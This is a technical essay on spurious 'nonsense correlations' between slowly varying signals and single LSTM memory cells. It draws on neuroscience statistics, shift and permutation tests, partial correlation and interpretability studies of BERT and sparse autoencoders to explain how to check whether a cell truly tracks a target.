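In 1926 the statistician Udny Yule called a strong correlation between unrelated series a "nonsense correlation". *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience* (Harris, 2021) recounts his example, a correlation between the death rate and the share of marriages conducted by the Church of England. Both were falling, and any two series that drift steadily in the same direction will correlate. In 1974 the economists Clive Granger and Paul Newbold showed that regressions between unrelated wandering series also tend to look statistically significant.

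A slow signal changes only a few times in a recording, so a cell's changes can easily coincide with it by chance. Suppose a cell switches from low to high once, 40% of the way through a sequence, and the target switches from low to high once, halfway through. Their correlation is 0.82, whether the sequence has 100 frames or 100,000. The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* describes a similar case from brain recording, in which an electrode drifts and loses a neuron after the first 100 trials. If the stimulus happened to appear mostly on the left in those trials, standard statistics would link the neuron's activity to the side the stimulus was on.

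Memory cells are prone to nonsense correlations because high forget-gate values make their states change slowly. Choosing the best match among hundreds of cells makes the problem worse.

### Effective sample size

The usual significance test for a correlation assumes that every frame is an independent observation, but in a slowly changing series, each frame mostly repeats the one before. The effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would give as much information as the series.

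One can estimate it from the first-order autocorrelation, which is the correlation between a series and the same series one step later. Call this $a$ for the cell and $b$ for the target, and assume that each value is a fixed fraction of the previous value plus fresh noise. Values $k$ steps apart then have correlations of $a^k$ and $b^k$. For unrelated series of $n$ independent values, the variance of $r$ is about $1/n$. With autocorrelation in both series, it becomes about

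$$ \frac{1}{n}\left(1 + 2\sum_{k\ge 1} a^k b^k\right) = \frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1+ab}{1-ab} , $$

so the effective sample size is

$$ n_{\text{eff}} \approx n\,\frac{1-ab}{1+ab} . $$

If either series has no autocorrelation, $ab$ is zero and the effective sample size equals the actual number of samples. It is smaller only when both the cell and the target change slowly.

The formula is easy to apply to a memory cell whose gates stay constant and whose proposed contributions are independent from step to step, because the cell's autocorrelation then equals its forget gate, $f$. If the target is as slow as the cell, the effective sample size is close to the recording's length divided by the cell's memory length, $1/(1-f)$. A forget gate of 0.98 gives a memory length of 50 steps, so 1,000 frames have an effective sample size of about 20. At 0.995, the memory length is 200 steps and the effective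 sample size is about 5.

The table shows the formula's results for 1,000 frames. The last column gives the typical strongest correlation, positive or negative, among 256 cells that are independent of one another and unrelated to the target.

| Autocorrelation of cell and target | Effective sample size | Size of r that one cell exceeds 5% of the time | Typical best of 256 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
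| 0 | 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 105 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 0.98 | 20 | 0.44 | about 0.6 |
| 0.995 | 5 | 0.88 | above 0.9 |

The strongest of 256 chance correlations usually lies about three standard deviations from zero, because roughly one normally distributed value in 370 lies further out. With 20 effective observations, the standard deviation of $r$ is about 0.22, which puts the strongest chance correlation at about 0.67, or slightly lower because $r$ can't exceed 1.

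These values show the size of the problem but are too rough to use as thresholds, especially in the bottom row. The formula probably overstates the best correlation there, because series of this kind also contain some fast variation, which unrelated series don't share. The cells of a real network also aren't independent, since they receive the same inputs and feed into one another, so 256 cells may give far fewer than 256 separate chances of a match. Their gates also change from step to step, which the formula doesn't account for. It is safer to simulate unrelated series with the right properties, or to build unrelated pairs from the network's own recordings.

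The values do not apply to cell 120 either, since Wu and King give neither its autocorrelation nor the number of frames. Averaging $r$ over many sequences makes chance matches much weaker, because chance correlations in opposite directions largely cancel. With fifty separate sequences of 20 effective observations each, or about 1,000 in total, the best of 256 unrelated cells would typically reach an average of only about 0.1. A correlation of 0.9 over dozens of sentences would therefore be very hard to explain by slow drift alone, but the same value in one short stretch of speech could be a nonsense correlation.

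### Evidence from brain recordings

Neuroscientists have studied this problem closely because they often record many neurons and search for those whose firing follows a slowly changing variable. One such variable is an action value, the reward an animal expects from a particular action. Many studies had reported neurons in the striatum, a region deep in the brain, whose firing followed action values.

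Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, tested the standard analysis on simulated neurons. In each simulated session, a learner chose repeatedly between two actions whose chances of reward changed from block to block, and its action values drifted as it learned. The researchers then simulated 20,000 neurons that had no connection with the task. The firing rates of these neurons followed a random walk, in which each rate was the previous rate plus a small random step. The analysis counted a neuron as coding an action value if its firing correlated significantly with exactly one of the two values, which should happen by chance slightly less than 10% of the time. It counted 42% of the random-walk neurons, and also 42% of simulated neurons that did follow an action value. The share of neurons passing the test therefore did not show whether any of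 them coded an action value.

Real neurons gave similar results. The researchers compared the simulated action values with recordings from unrelated experiments and classified as "action-value neurons" 36% of 89 neurons from a monkey's motor cortex and 23% of 39 neurons from the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats.

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein lengthened the sessions by doubling the number of blocks, but the share of false detections did not fall. A random walk never settles around an average, so its slow movements grow with the length of the recording. Meanwhile, the correlation needed to pass the usual test shrinks as trials accumulate. Longer recordings are more useful for an LSTM cell whose forget gate stays well below 1. But a cell with a forget gate of 0.9987 has a memory length of about 770 steps, so within a 600-frame sentence it can behave much like a random walk.

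In *Neurons in the mouse brain correlate with cryptocurrency price*, Meijer (2021) used public recordings of 40,010 neurons from 58 mice. He correlated each neuron's spike count per minute with the price of Bitcoin at the time of the recording, which the mice could not have known. The correlation was significant for 70.5% of the neurons. When he replaced the price with random numbers, which have no slow drift, it was significant for 4.9%, close to the 5% expected by chance. Filtering the slow trends out of the price sharply reduced the share of significant neurons.

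The standard Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, did not solve the problem, and 34.7% of the neurons still passed. The correction depends on accurate individual p-values, but these were wrong because they treated each minute as independent.

Another common check, shuffling the target, also failed. Meijer shuffled the price series many times and counted a neuron as significant if it correlated better with the real series than with nearly all the shuffled ones. By this test, 41.5% of the neurons were significant. Shuffling single time points destroys the slow movements that cause nonsense correlations, so the real series looks exceptional. The same objection applies to a memory cell that correlates better with the target than with thousands of frame-by-frame shuffles of it.

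### Tests that allow for slow drift

Harris argues that a correlation between two time series should mean a relation that holds consistently across repeats of the experiment. Many time points within one session cannot replace those repeats. His tests therefore compare the real pairing of two series with other pairings that keep the slow changes in both.

The pseudosession test requires that the experimenter generated one of the series at random. Suppose the experimenter switched the more likely side of a stimulus at random times. The test then has four steps:

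1. Measure how well the neurons predict the actual sequence of sides.
2. Generate a new sequence with the same random procedure.
3. Refit the prediction to the new sequence, using the original neural recording, and measure its accuracy.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, and find where the actual accuracy ranks among the others.

The neurons never responded to the generated sequences, so any accuracy in predicting them from the neurons' activity comes from chance matches between slowly varying series. If the actual sequence is no easier to predict, there is no evidence of a relation. The test is valid with any measure of association, though a poor measure makes real relations harder to detect.

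The session-permutation test works for variables that the experimenter didn't generate, such as running speed, but it needs several sessions recorded under the same conditions. The experimenter measures the association between neural activity and behaviour in each session and adds up the results, then shuffles the behavioural recordings among the sessions, keeping each recording intact, and recalculates the sum. Repeating the shuffle shows how large the sum becomes when the pairing is arbitrary. Harris recommends at least five sessions, which allow 120 arrangements.

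Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein used a similar test on real recordings from the basal ganglia, the group of brain regions that includes the striatum. They compared each neuron's correlation with the action values from its own session to its correlations with action values from other sessions. The share classified as action-value neurons fell from 32% to 3.6%. However, the test detected only 29% of the simulated neurons that did code action values, compared with 42% for the standard analysis. In Meijer's data, comparing each neuron with 1,000 stretches of the Bitcoin price from other times reduced the share of significant neurons to 5.6%.

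The linear-shift test needs only one recording. Harris (2020), in *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series*, describes it as follows, for a recording of $T$ steps and a maximum shift of $N$:

1. Cut $N$ steps from each end of one series, leaving a central segment of $T-2N$ steps.
2. Correlate this segment with the simultaneous segment of the other series.
3. Slide the second segment from $N$ steps earlier to $N$ steps later and calculate the correlation at every position.
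4. Count how many of the $2N+1$ positions, including the unshifted one, give a correlation at least as strong as the unshifted one. Call this count $m$.
5. Reject chance at significance level $\alpha$ if $m \le \alpha(N+1)$.

With $N=19$ and a 5% level, the unshifted correlation must exceed all 38 shifted ones. The threshold is based on $N+1$ rather than the number of positions, $2N+1$, because neighbouring shifts give similar correlations. Harris proves that using $2N+1$ can produce up to twice the intended rate of false positives.

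The proof is simple when the unshifted value must be a peak, meaning the only highest value within $N$ steps. Two positions at most $N$ steps apart can't both be peaks, because each value would have to be higher than the other, so any run of $N+1$ positions contains at most one peak. If all positions are equally likely to be peaks, the unshifted one has at most a $1/(N+1)$ chance of being one, which is 5% when $N=19$.

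All positions are equally likely only if the sliding series is stationary, meaning its statistical behaviour does not change over time. The start-up steps often violate this, which is another reason to delete them. Slower signals also need a larger maximum shift. If both signals have a memory length of 50 steps, sliding one by 19 steps hardly changes the correlation, so a real relation may not stand out. A larger $N$ helps but shortens the central segment.

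*A Spectral Boundary for Independence Learnability* (2026) builds a more general test of independence that also ranks the unshifted score among shifted ones. Harris's version works with any measure of association, including the highest correlation over all of a network's cells, so one test can account for both the slow drift and the choice of the best cell.

### Remedies that often fail

In his 2021 paper, Harris compared ten remedies on simulated data. Each simulation had 10 neurons recorded over 200 trials, with firing rates that combined slow random noise and an average of two gradual jumps. The target was either a block variable, which switched between 0 and 1 every 50 to 70 trials, or a continuous variable generated the same way as the firing rates. Harris ran 1,000 simulations of each kind, using linear regression to predict the target from all 10 neurons. The standard significance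 test found a relation in every simulation, although the neurons and the target were unrelated.

The table gives the false positive rates of several of the methods. Cross-validation fits the regression on part of the data and tests it on the rest, so a false positive there means the neurons improved the prediction on the test part.

| Method | Block target | Continuous target |
|---|---|---|
| Standard significance test | 100% | 100% |
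| Cross-validation, random trials held out | 100% | 100% |
| Cross-validation, runs of consecutive trials held out | 54% | 92% |
| Forecasting later trials from earlier ones | 1% | 61% |
| Linear shift, strict threshold | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| Linear shift, looser threshold | 4.2% | 5.1% |

Cross-validation fails because slow trends continue from the training trials into the test trials. If the test trials are chosen at random, each sits between training trials with nearly the same values. Holding out a block of consecutive trials reduces this problem but does not remove it, because two slow trends can match by chance across the whole session.

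For the same reason, checking the top cell on the second half of the same sequence would do little to rule out a chance match. We would not expect a chance match in one sequence to recur with the same sign in separate sequences.

A circular shift moves one series along and attaches the part that runs off the end to the beginning. Unlike the linear shift, it keeps every data point, but it usually creates a sudden jump, absent from the original series, where the old end meets the old beginning. This jump alone makes the shifted versions match the target less well, so the original looks better than it should. Phase randomisation, which scrambles the timing of a signal's component waves, also distorts the comparison because it forces the end of each artificial series to meet its beginning and adds fast variation that the original lacks. Both methods gave far more false positives than the linear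 shift.

Other remedies are meant to remove the slow movement before the test. Detrending subtracts a fitted line. A more thorough method predicts each value from earlier ones and analyses only the prediction errors. Either would work if it removed all the autocorrelation. But when Harris applied a first-order prediction model to his data, slow trends remained and the standard test still gave too many false positives. LSTM cells are hard to model this way because the forget gate changes at every step. A cell may hold its value through one phoneme and discard it in the next, which a model with one fixed rate of decay can't describe. Harris notes that one can still remove autocorrelation before a linear-shift test, where incomplete removal does no harm.

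### Pairing states with the wrong sequence

A network is easier to test than a brain. The experimenter controls its inputs and can run it on as many sequences as needed, always recording the same cells. Each sequence serves as a repeat of the experiment, so the session-permutation test carries over directly. One pairs the cell states from one sequence with the target from another and finds the best correlation among all the cells:

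```
observed = the largest |score[k, L]| over all cells k and lags L

repeat 999 times:
    reassign the targets at random among the sequences
    for each cell k and lag L:
        for each sequence s:
            r[s] = pearson(c[k] in s, the target now paired with s)
        mismatched[k, L] = average of r[s]
    record the largest |mismatched[k, L]|

p = (1 + number of recorded values >= observed) / 1000
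```

The procedure moves each target as a whole, which preserves the target's slow variation. Every repetition searches all the cells and lags and keeps only the best score, as the original ranking did. The procedure therefore needs no correction for the number of cells and doesn't assume they are independent. If the 256 cells are near copies of a few patterns, the best mismatched score will be lower, and so will the threshold.

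The same recorded maxima can be used to test other cells. A cell passes at the 5% level, after allowing for the search, if its score exceeds 95% of them. On the confirmation sequences, the cell, lag and sign are already fixed, so the test needs only that cell's score in each repetition.

When the sequences in a mismatched pair differ in length, the simplest solution is to cut both to the shorter length. For a fair comparison, the observed score should also be calculated on sequences cut to similar lengths. Stretching one sequence to fit another would change how fast its values vary. Pairs should also stay aligned at their starting points, which preserves any shape that all the sequences share. For example, most recorded sentences begin and end in silence, so a cell that only marks the beginning and end of a sentence may correlate well with the loudness of any sentence of similar length. Its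 mismatched scores will then be high too, which shows that the cell's match depends little on the particular sentence.

For river models, the sequences can be separate years. A cell that follows the seasons will correlate with the river flow of almost any year, and the test shows whether it also follows what was unusual about a particular year. Kratzert and colleagues' 13 test years would be enough. Shifting by a few months would be misleading because it would compare winter with summer. The states can also come from one river basin and the target from another.

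*A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025), which covers recordings from 139 mice, is a close precedent. Stimuli appeared on a random side, so the researchers typically generated 200 pseudosessions to test whether neurons encoded that side. They could not do this for how fast a mouse turned a wheel, because they had no good model of how mice produce that speed. Instead they paired the neural recording with wheel movements from another mouse's session, which they call an imposter session. Harris and Meijer co-wrote the study, so it does not independently support these methods, but it shows that the tests are practical on a very large dataset.

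Some studies of recurrent networks rely on consistency across recordings without this comparison. *Spatio-temporal Dynamics of Intrinsic Networks in Functional Magnetic Imaging Data* (2016) correlated the hidden units of a network trained on brain scans with records of whether each person was awake or asleep, and found several units with consistent correlations across subjects. This is better evidence than a match in one subject, since nonsense correlations would vary in sign between subjects. But if most subjects fell asleep as the scan went on, a unit that only drifted in one direction would be just as consistent. Correlating each subject's hidden units with another subject's sleep record would help to distinguish a unit that drifts from one that tracks sleep.

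More recent work often uses a shuffled control instead. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) trains regressions to read physical quantities from a model's internal state, and reports their error as a percentage of the error of a control trained on shuffled targets. It also puts each episode entirely in either the training set or the test set. For slow signals, this precaution is more important than the shuffled control, because a control that shuffles single time steps removes the drift it would need to reproduce.

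A memory cell can pass the mismatched test fairly easily. The cell and the network's output are both calculated from the same inputs, so they are almost certain to be related, whereas a mouse's neurons and the Bitcoin price have no common source and could realistically be independent. With enough sequences, even a weak relation will be statistically significant. The gap between the observed correlation and the mismatched scores is therefore more informative than the p-value. An observed correlation of 0.9 means much more if the best mismatched score is usually 0.2 than if it is usually 0.8.

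Controlling the inputs doesn't show whether a cell affects the output. If an experimenter randomises an input and the cell's state follows it, the input caused the change in the cell. But the output follows the same input, possibly through other cells.

### Comparing with an untrained network

Besides testing mismatched sequences, where the cell and the target respond to different inputs, one can measure how high the correlation gets when they respond to the same inputs but the cell has learned nothing. One runs an untrained network with the same design and random starting weights on the same sequences, correlates its cells with the original target, which comes from the trained network or from measurements, and records the best match. Repeating this with perhaps 20 sets of random weights gives a range of scores to compare with the trained network's.

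Recurrent networks with random weights mix current and past inputs in many ways, and some of the mixtures are bound to resemble a given signal. Engineers have long used this in reservoir computing, where they leave the recurrent weights random and train only the output layer. *Analyzing analytical methods* (2020) notes that researchers have recovered substantial information about language from untrained recurrent networks, and uses such networks to show what training changes.

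*On the Interpretability of Deep Learning Based Models for Knowledge Tracing* (2021) compares two LSTM networks that predict whether students will answer their next questions correctly. The researchers trained all of one network but only the final layer of the other, leaving its LSTM random. On two versions of one dataset, the fully trained network reached AUCs of 0.81 and 0.82, while the network with the random LSTM reached 0.79 on both. On a third dataset, they scored 0.70 and 0.67, respectively. Random guessing would give 0.5, so the network with the random LSTM achieved most of the fully trained network's improvement over chance.

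These results concern a readout that combines all the hidden values, and the best single cell of a random network may match the target much less closely. Still, they show that a recurrent layer can contain information about a target without having learned to represent it. The speech network's input features are especially rich, so a random cell driven by them might follow a mel-cepstral coefficient quite closely. If the best untrained cell reached a correlation of 0.85, training would have added little to cell 120's 0.9, whereas if it reached only 0.4, the match would be largely due to training.

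Comparing a trained network with an untrained one can make the trained network's top correlation look more meaningful than it is if the untrained cells change much faster. With forget gates starting at around 0.73, an untrained cell has a memory length of less than four steps, while training may produce cells with memory lengths of hundreds of steps. A slowly changing target will then correlate better with the trained cells simply because they also change slowly. To check for this, one can raise the untrained network's forget-gate biases until its memory lengths are similar to those of the trained network, then repeat the comparison.

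Randomising only the speech network's LSTM layer tests whether training that layer produced the match, since the trained feed-forward layers before it may already compute something close to the target. Randomising every layer tests the effect of training the whole network. If the match remains when only the LSTM layer is random but disappears when every layer is, the feed-forward layers probably learned the signal and the memory cell merely follows it.

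## Separating the target from other signals that move with it

A cell can correlate with the target far better than chance and still track a different signal that rises and falls with the target. Four situations commonly cause this.

The cell may copy or smooth an input that also drives the target. Wu and King's inputs include the identities of the current phoneme and its neighbours. Vowels are loud and rich in bass, while an "s" is quieter and rich in treble, so these inputs alone largely determine the first coefficient. A cell that averaged "vowel" or "not a vowel" over the last few frames would produce a smooth curve much like the coefficient's.

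The cell may track position in the sequence. Speakers tend to get quieter towards the end of a sentence, so a cell that only counts frames will correlate somewhat with loudness. Pairing the states with the loudness of a different sentence reveals such a cell, but not one that tracks position within each phoneme, because phoneme boundaries fall at different frames in different sentences. The speech network receives both kinds of position as inputs.

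A cell that correlates with the target may be tracking another output. The network computes all 259 output features from the same hidden state, and many of them change together. When a vowel is followed by an "s", voicing stops, loudness drops and the spectrum shifts towards higher frequencies, so a cell that tracks any one of these will correlate with the others. River models present the same difficulty when two soil stores fill after the same rain. Printing the cell's correlation with every output next to its correlation with the target is a useful first check.

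Finally, the match may hold only on the data tested. In an example from Oikarinen and colleagues, a unit responds to pets, and the test images show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The description "pet" fits better than "dog" only because of the cat. Without that image, both descriptions would fit perfectly, and no similarity measure could distinguish them.

### Holding a rival signal fixed

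Partial correlation measures how closely two variables agree after one removes whatever a third variable predicts about each of them. For a cell $c$, a target $y$ and a rival signal $x$, it is

$$ r_{cy\mid x} = \frac{r_{cy} - r_{cx}\,r_{xy}}{\sqrt{1-r_{cx}^2}\,\sqrt{1-r_{xy}^2}} , $$

where each $r$ on the right is an ordinary Pearson correlation. *Extending Modified Module Analysis to Include Correct Responses* (2020), a study of answers to a physics test, explains the same quantity through regression. One fits a line that predicts the cell from the rival and another that predicts the target from the rival, then correlates the two sets of prediction errors.

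Suppose a cell has a correlation of 0.90 with the target and 0.95 with an input, and the input has a correlation of 0.93 with the target. These numbers are invented, since Wu and King report only the 0.9. The partial correlation is

$$ \frac{0.90 - 0.95 \times 0.93}{\sqrt{1-0.95^2}\,\sqrt{1-0.93^2}} = \frac{0.0165}{0.1148} \approx 0.14 . $$

The input alone explains 86.5% of the target's variance, and adding the cell raises this to only 86.8%. By contrast, with the target held fixed, the cell still has a correlation of 0.71 with the input. The cell follows the input, and its correlation of 0.90 with the target comes almost entirely from the input's own correlation with the target.

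*Testing for context-dependent changes in neural encoding in naturalistic experiments* (2022), a paper on statistics for neuroscience, defines a unit as "exclusively encoding" a variable if, once that variable is known, the other candidates carry no further information about the unit. Cell 120 fails this standard, though most readers probably take "cell 120 tracks the first coefficient" to mean something like it. To support that claim, one has to hold the target fixed and check that the cell's correlation with each other candidate falls to about zero.

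The method can control for several rival signals at once by including them all in the regressions. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) uses yes-or-no indicators as controls, and converts the variables to ranks first for the Spearman version. Phoneme identity can be controlled for in the same way, with one indicator per phoneme. The regressions then subtract each phoneme's average from the cell state and from the coefficient, leaving only their variation among frames of the same phoneme.

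When signals are closely related, small changes in their correlations can change the partial correlation a lot. If the correlation between the cell and the input in the example were 0.90 instead of 0.95, the partial correlation would be 0.39 instead of 0.14. It is therefore worth fitting the regressions on one set of sequences, calculating the partial correlation on another, and reporting how much it varies between sequences. The prediction errors may also change slowly, so the comparison with mismatched sequences is still necessary.

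### What partial correlation misses

Partial correlation removes only the influence of signals the experimenter has measured. Suppose the cell and the target each have a correlation of 0.95 with some driving signal and otherwise have nothing in common. Their correlation with each other is then 0.90, and holding the driver fixed reduces it to zero. But if the experimenter's measurement of the driver has a correlation of only 0.9 with the driver itself, the partial correlation is still 0.64, which looks like a direct link between cell and target even though there is none.

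It also removes only linear relations at the chosen time step. The slow cell described earlier, driven by a sine wave, had a correlation of 0.38 with the wave's current value. Removing that value leaves 86% of the cell's variance, even though the wave was its only input. The controls should therefore include delayed copies of each input, or a running average over roughly the cell's memory length.

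In the speech network, the linguistic features also pass through three feed-forward layers before reaching the LSTM. These layers can combine the features in ways that a linear control on the raw inputs misses. The last layer's 512 outputs are better controls, if there are enough frames to fit a regression with that many predictors.

Adding controls eventually removes the correlation being measured. The network computes every cell from the current and past inputs, so a flexible enough regression on all those inputs would predict every cell perfectly. That would leave no variation to correlate with the output, even in a cell that carried the whole output.

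A milder version of this problem arises whenever the input reaches the output through the cell. The more closely the cell copies the input, the less important it appears when the input is held fixed. Suppose an input affects the target only through one cell, and the cell has a correlation of 0.90 with the target. If the cell's correlation with the input is 0.99, its partial correlation with the target, holding the input fixed, is 0.28. If the cell's correlation with the input is 0.999, the partial correlation falls to 0.09.

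*Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) makes the same objection to methods that force a model's predictions to be uncorrelated with a confound. These methods discard everything the confound could predict, which in scientific applications can include causal information. The paper also notes that some brain-imaging studies found that common versions of these methods removed too much.

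A low partial correlation shows that the cell helps little in predicting the target once the chosen rival signal is known, but it doesn't show that the network ignores the cell. A high partial correlation is informative only if the experimenter has measured the plausible rival signals well.

The rival signals must also differ at least sometimes, or they can't be separated. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) illustrates this with simulated pairs of correlated units. A unit that doesn't contribute to the output adds no information about the output beyond what a contributing partner carries, while a contributing unit always adds some as long as the correlation within the pair is below 1. If the correlation were exactly 1, no amount of data could separate the two units, and at 0.99 it would take a great deal.

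### Building inputs that pull the rivals apart

An alternative to adjusting for a rival signal is to run the network on inputs where the rival and the target diverge, and see which one the cell tracks. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for studying how models change during training, states the principle that an interpretation identifying a real mechanism should predict behaviour on data that preserve the mechanism but break competing shortcuts.

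New inputs that reduce the correlation between two rival signals can make them much easier to tell apart. If the signals have a correlation of 0.93 and are each scaled to a standard deviation of 1, their difference has a standard deviation of only 0.37, so they nearly agree on most frames. If new inputs reduce the correlation to zero, the difference has a standard deviation of 1.41, and no cell can have a correlation above 0.71 with both signals.

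A speech model makes this fairly easy because its input is a description of a sentence rather than a recording. The experimenter can describe sentences that nobody has spoken and use the network's own output as the target. To separate voicing from the first coefficient, one could replace each "s" with a "z", which is voiced like a vowel but hisses like an "s". A cell that tracks voicing should then move to its level during vowels, while a cell that tracks the coefficient should move only as far as the generated coefficient does.

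Separating the coefficient from position within a phoneme requires no new sentences. Position rises through every phoneme, but the coefficient rises through some and falls through others, so one can calculate the cell's average trajectory separately for the phonemes where the coefficient rises and those where it falls. A cell that follows position will have the same average trajectory in both groups.

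One way to test Wu and King's suggestion that the cell stores a trend is to compare frames with the same current input but a different past. Pairs of sentences could begin with different words and end in the same ones, with matching numbers of words and syllables so that the position features agree too. Far enough into the shared words, the features for neighbouring phonemes also match, so a cell that only copies its current input must have the same value in both sentences, and any difference reflects memory. If the difference in the cell follows the difference in the generated coefficient over many such pairs, the cell tracks the coefficient in a way that the current input can't explain.

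For a river model, the main rivals of snow are low temperature and accumulated precipitation, all of which change over the winter. Two unusual winters are enough to separate them:

| Winter | A cell that tracks snow | A cell that follows temperature | A cell that adds up precipitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold and dry | Stays near its autumn level | Changes as usual | Stays near its autumn level |
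| Warm and wet | Stays near its autumn level | Stays near its autumn level | Changes as usual |

Only the snow cell should stay near its autumn level in both winters. The experimenter could edit the weather data, but it is better to use real winters from other years and basins. Raising the temperature without changing the other weather inputs may create combinations that never occur in nature, and the cell may not respond to these as it normally does.

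Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, faced the same problem with counting. They trained LSTMs, GRUs and transformers (which look back over all the earlier inputs instead of carrying a memory vector) to produce as many response symbols as there were demonstration symbols. During the demonstration, the count and the position in the sequence both rise by one with each symbol. For some of the transformers, Grant and colleagues therefore gave each place in the demonstration a 20% chance of holding a "void" symbol, which the network had to leave out of the count.

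This prevents a network from solving the task by position alone, but it would do little to separate count from position in a correlation within one sequence. With voids scattered at that rate among 20 demonstration symbols, the count and the position would still typically correlate above 0.99. A better test would compare different sequences at the same position, where the counts vary, or insert a long run of voids and check whether the cell's state stops changing. An LSTM would need to be trained on void symbols first, or its response to them would mean little. The response phase separates the count from the position without voids, because the number of symbols still to produce falls while the position continues to rise.

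An edit meant to separate two signals sometimes changes both, so one should calculate the correlations among the competing signals on the edited inputs before scoring the cell on those inputs.

### When a unit's meaning changes with the dataset

Researchers have studied this problem mostly in language models that are not recurrent. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran sentences from four collections through BERT, a transformer, and looked at the ten sentences in each collection that most strongly activated a given neuron.

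For neuron 221, the top sentences from a question-and-answer website were questions about the meaning of songs. In one set of Wikipedia passages, the top sentences described historical events and began with a date. In novels, they described people taking things out of bags and pockets. Anyone who looked at only one collection would have been confident but wrong about what the neuron represents.

Neuron 221 was not unusual. For 25 randomly chosen neurons, two annotators agreed that there was a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences, compared with 14% of random sets of sentences. But each neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average across the four collections. Random mixtures of neurons produced patterns just as often as single neurons did. Bolukbasi and colleagues think the illusion arises partly because the collections occupy separate regions of the model's activation space. Sentences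 that are close together in that space also tend to resemble each other, so the extreme sentences in any direction look like a coherent group.

A correlation over every time step is less exposed to this than a reading of ten extreme examples, but Bolukbasi and colleagues also ran a test that is closer to tracking. They divided each neuron's activations into five bands and checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily from one band to the next. This held for between 23% and 30% of neuron-word pairs within a single collection, and for 1.9% in all four. Chance would produce far fewer than 1.9%, so some of the relations are general, but only about one in fourteen of those found in one collection held in all of them. Sampling noise probably explains some of the failures, since a pair fails if even one band is out of order.

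*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) gives two reasons why its results may avoid the illusion. It studies neurons that promote one specific next word, which should behave more consistently than most neurons, and it draws its examples from a broad mixture of texts. The paper notes that a neuron might still reach its highest values in only one kind of text.

More recent studies often examine the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a layer's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hoped these features would have clearer meanings than single neurons, which can respond to unrelated things. *DUNE* (2026), for example, describes a neuron in Google's Gemma 3 that responds to both web-page styling and conversational prose. But Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders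 Generalize?*, found that features of Gemma 2 that indicated whether a question was answerable transferred inconsistently from one dataset to another. The performance of regressions on the model's full activations also varied widely on new datasets, so using the whole vector instead of a single unit does not solve the problem.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) made large-scale use of inputs that separate rival explanations. Other researchers had identified "reasoning features" by their higher activation on text with step-by-step reasoning. Such text also contains many words like "wait" and "therefore", so a feature that only detects those words would also activate more on it.

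Ma and colleagues took the 100 best candidate reasoning features in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, and inserted a few of the words that most activated each feature into ordinary text. Between 45% and 90% of the candidates responded. They tested 248 of the rest by having a language model write text that activated the feature but contained no reasoning, and paraphrase reasoning so that it no longer activated the feature. None of the 248 qualified as a genuine reasoning feature.

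The zero depends on a strict test, in which the language model had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples. The 45% to 90% includes small effects, and each feature was judged by the insertion method that affected it most. A memory cell with a correlation of 0.9 would probably fail a similar search, because its state already differs noticeably from the target on many frames. For continuous signals, it makes more sense to compare how well the target and each rival predict the cell on the new inputs than to label the cell genuine or not.

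*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviews 138 studies and grades the evidence for a feature's description. It rates selected activating examples as weak evidence and successful prediction on unseen examples as moderate. Stronger evidence requires counterexamples and near misses, and the description must also distinguish the feature from similar ones. The review adds that a test should vary only what the claim allows to vary. For example, a unit should keep responding when the words change if it is said to detect a grammatical form, but not necessarily if it is said to detect a word.

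These findings concern transformers, so the percentages can't be carried over to LSTM cells, but the precautions still apply because they require only a unit's activations and a choice of inputs. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) warns that a feature which links gender with profession may have a different function in text where the two are unrelated. In the same way, a cell in a river model that tracks snow in ordinary years should also be checked in droughts and unusually warm winters, and a cell in a speech model should be checked on questions and lists as well as plain statements. Separate correlations for each kind of data are more useful than one overall average, which would hide a failure in a rare kind.

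Even an accurate description may fit many units. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) re-examined 722 features that experts had labelled by hand in two language models, and found that 82.1% shared their label with at least one other feature. 101 features had the label "plural nouns". Some of this overlap is expected, because the features come from many layers and the labels average only three words.

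McCann proposes, but has not yet tried, a test that uses only texts on which one feature is active and a similar one is not, to see whether the description predicts which feature is active. For memory cells, one could rescale the top cell and the runner-up to match the target as closely as possible, then compare their errors at the steps where they differ most. If the top cell is no closer to the target at those steps, the comparison gives no reason to think it tracks the target better than the runner-up does.

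## Signals spread over several cells

The readout adds up contributions from every cell, so an LSTM's design doesn't force a signal into a single cell. The network may represent the signal as a difference between two cells, as a sum over many, or as near copies in several cells. Ranking single cells by correlation will find the copies, but it can miss a difference or a sum.

### Differences, sums and copies

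Suppose a target $y$ has a standard deviation of 1 and an unrelated slow signal $s$ has a standard deviation of 3. One cell holds $s+y$ and another holds $s-y$. Their correlations with the target are 0.32 and −0.32, because the slow signal makes up 90% of each cell's variance. The ranking would place both cells far down the list, but half the difference between them is exactly $y$, so a weighted sum of the two can recover the target.

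If the target has a standard deviation of 1 and each of 100 cells holds the target plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 3, each cell's correlation with the target is only 0.32. Averaging the cells cuts the noise to a tenth, and the average has a correlation of 0.96. So even if no single cell correlates strongly with the target, the network may still contain the signal.

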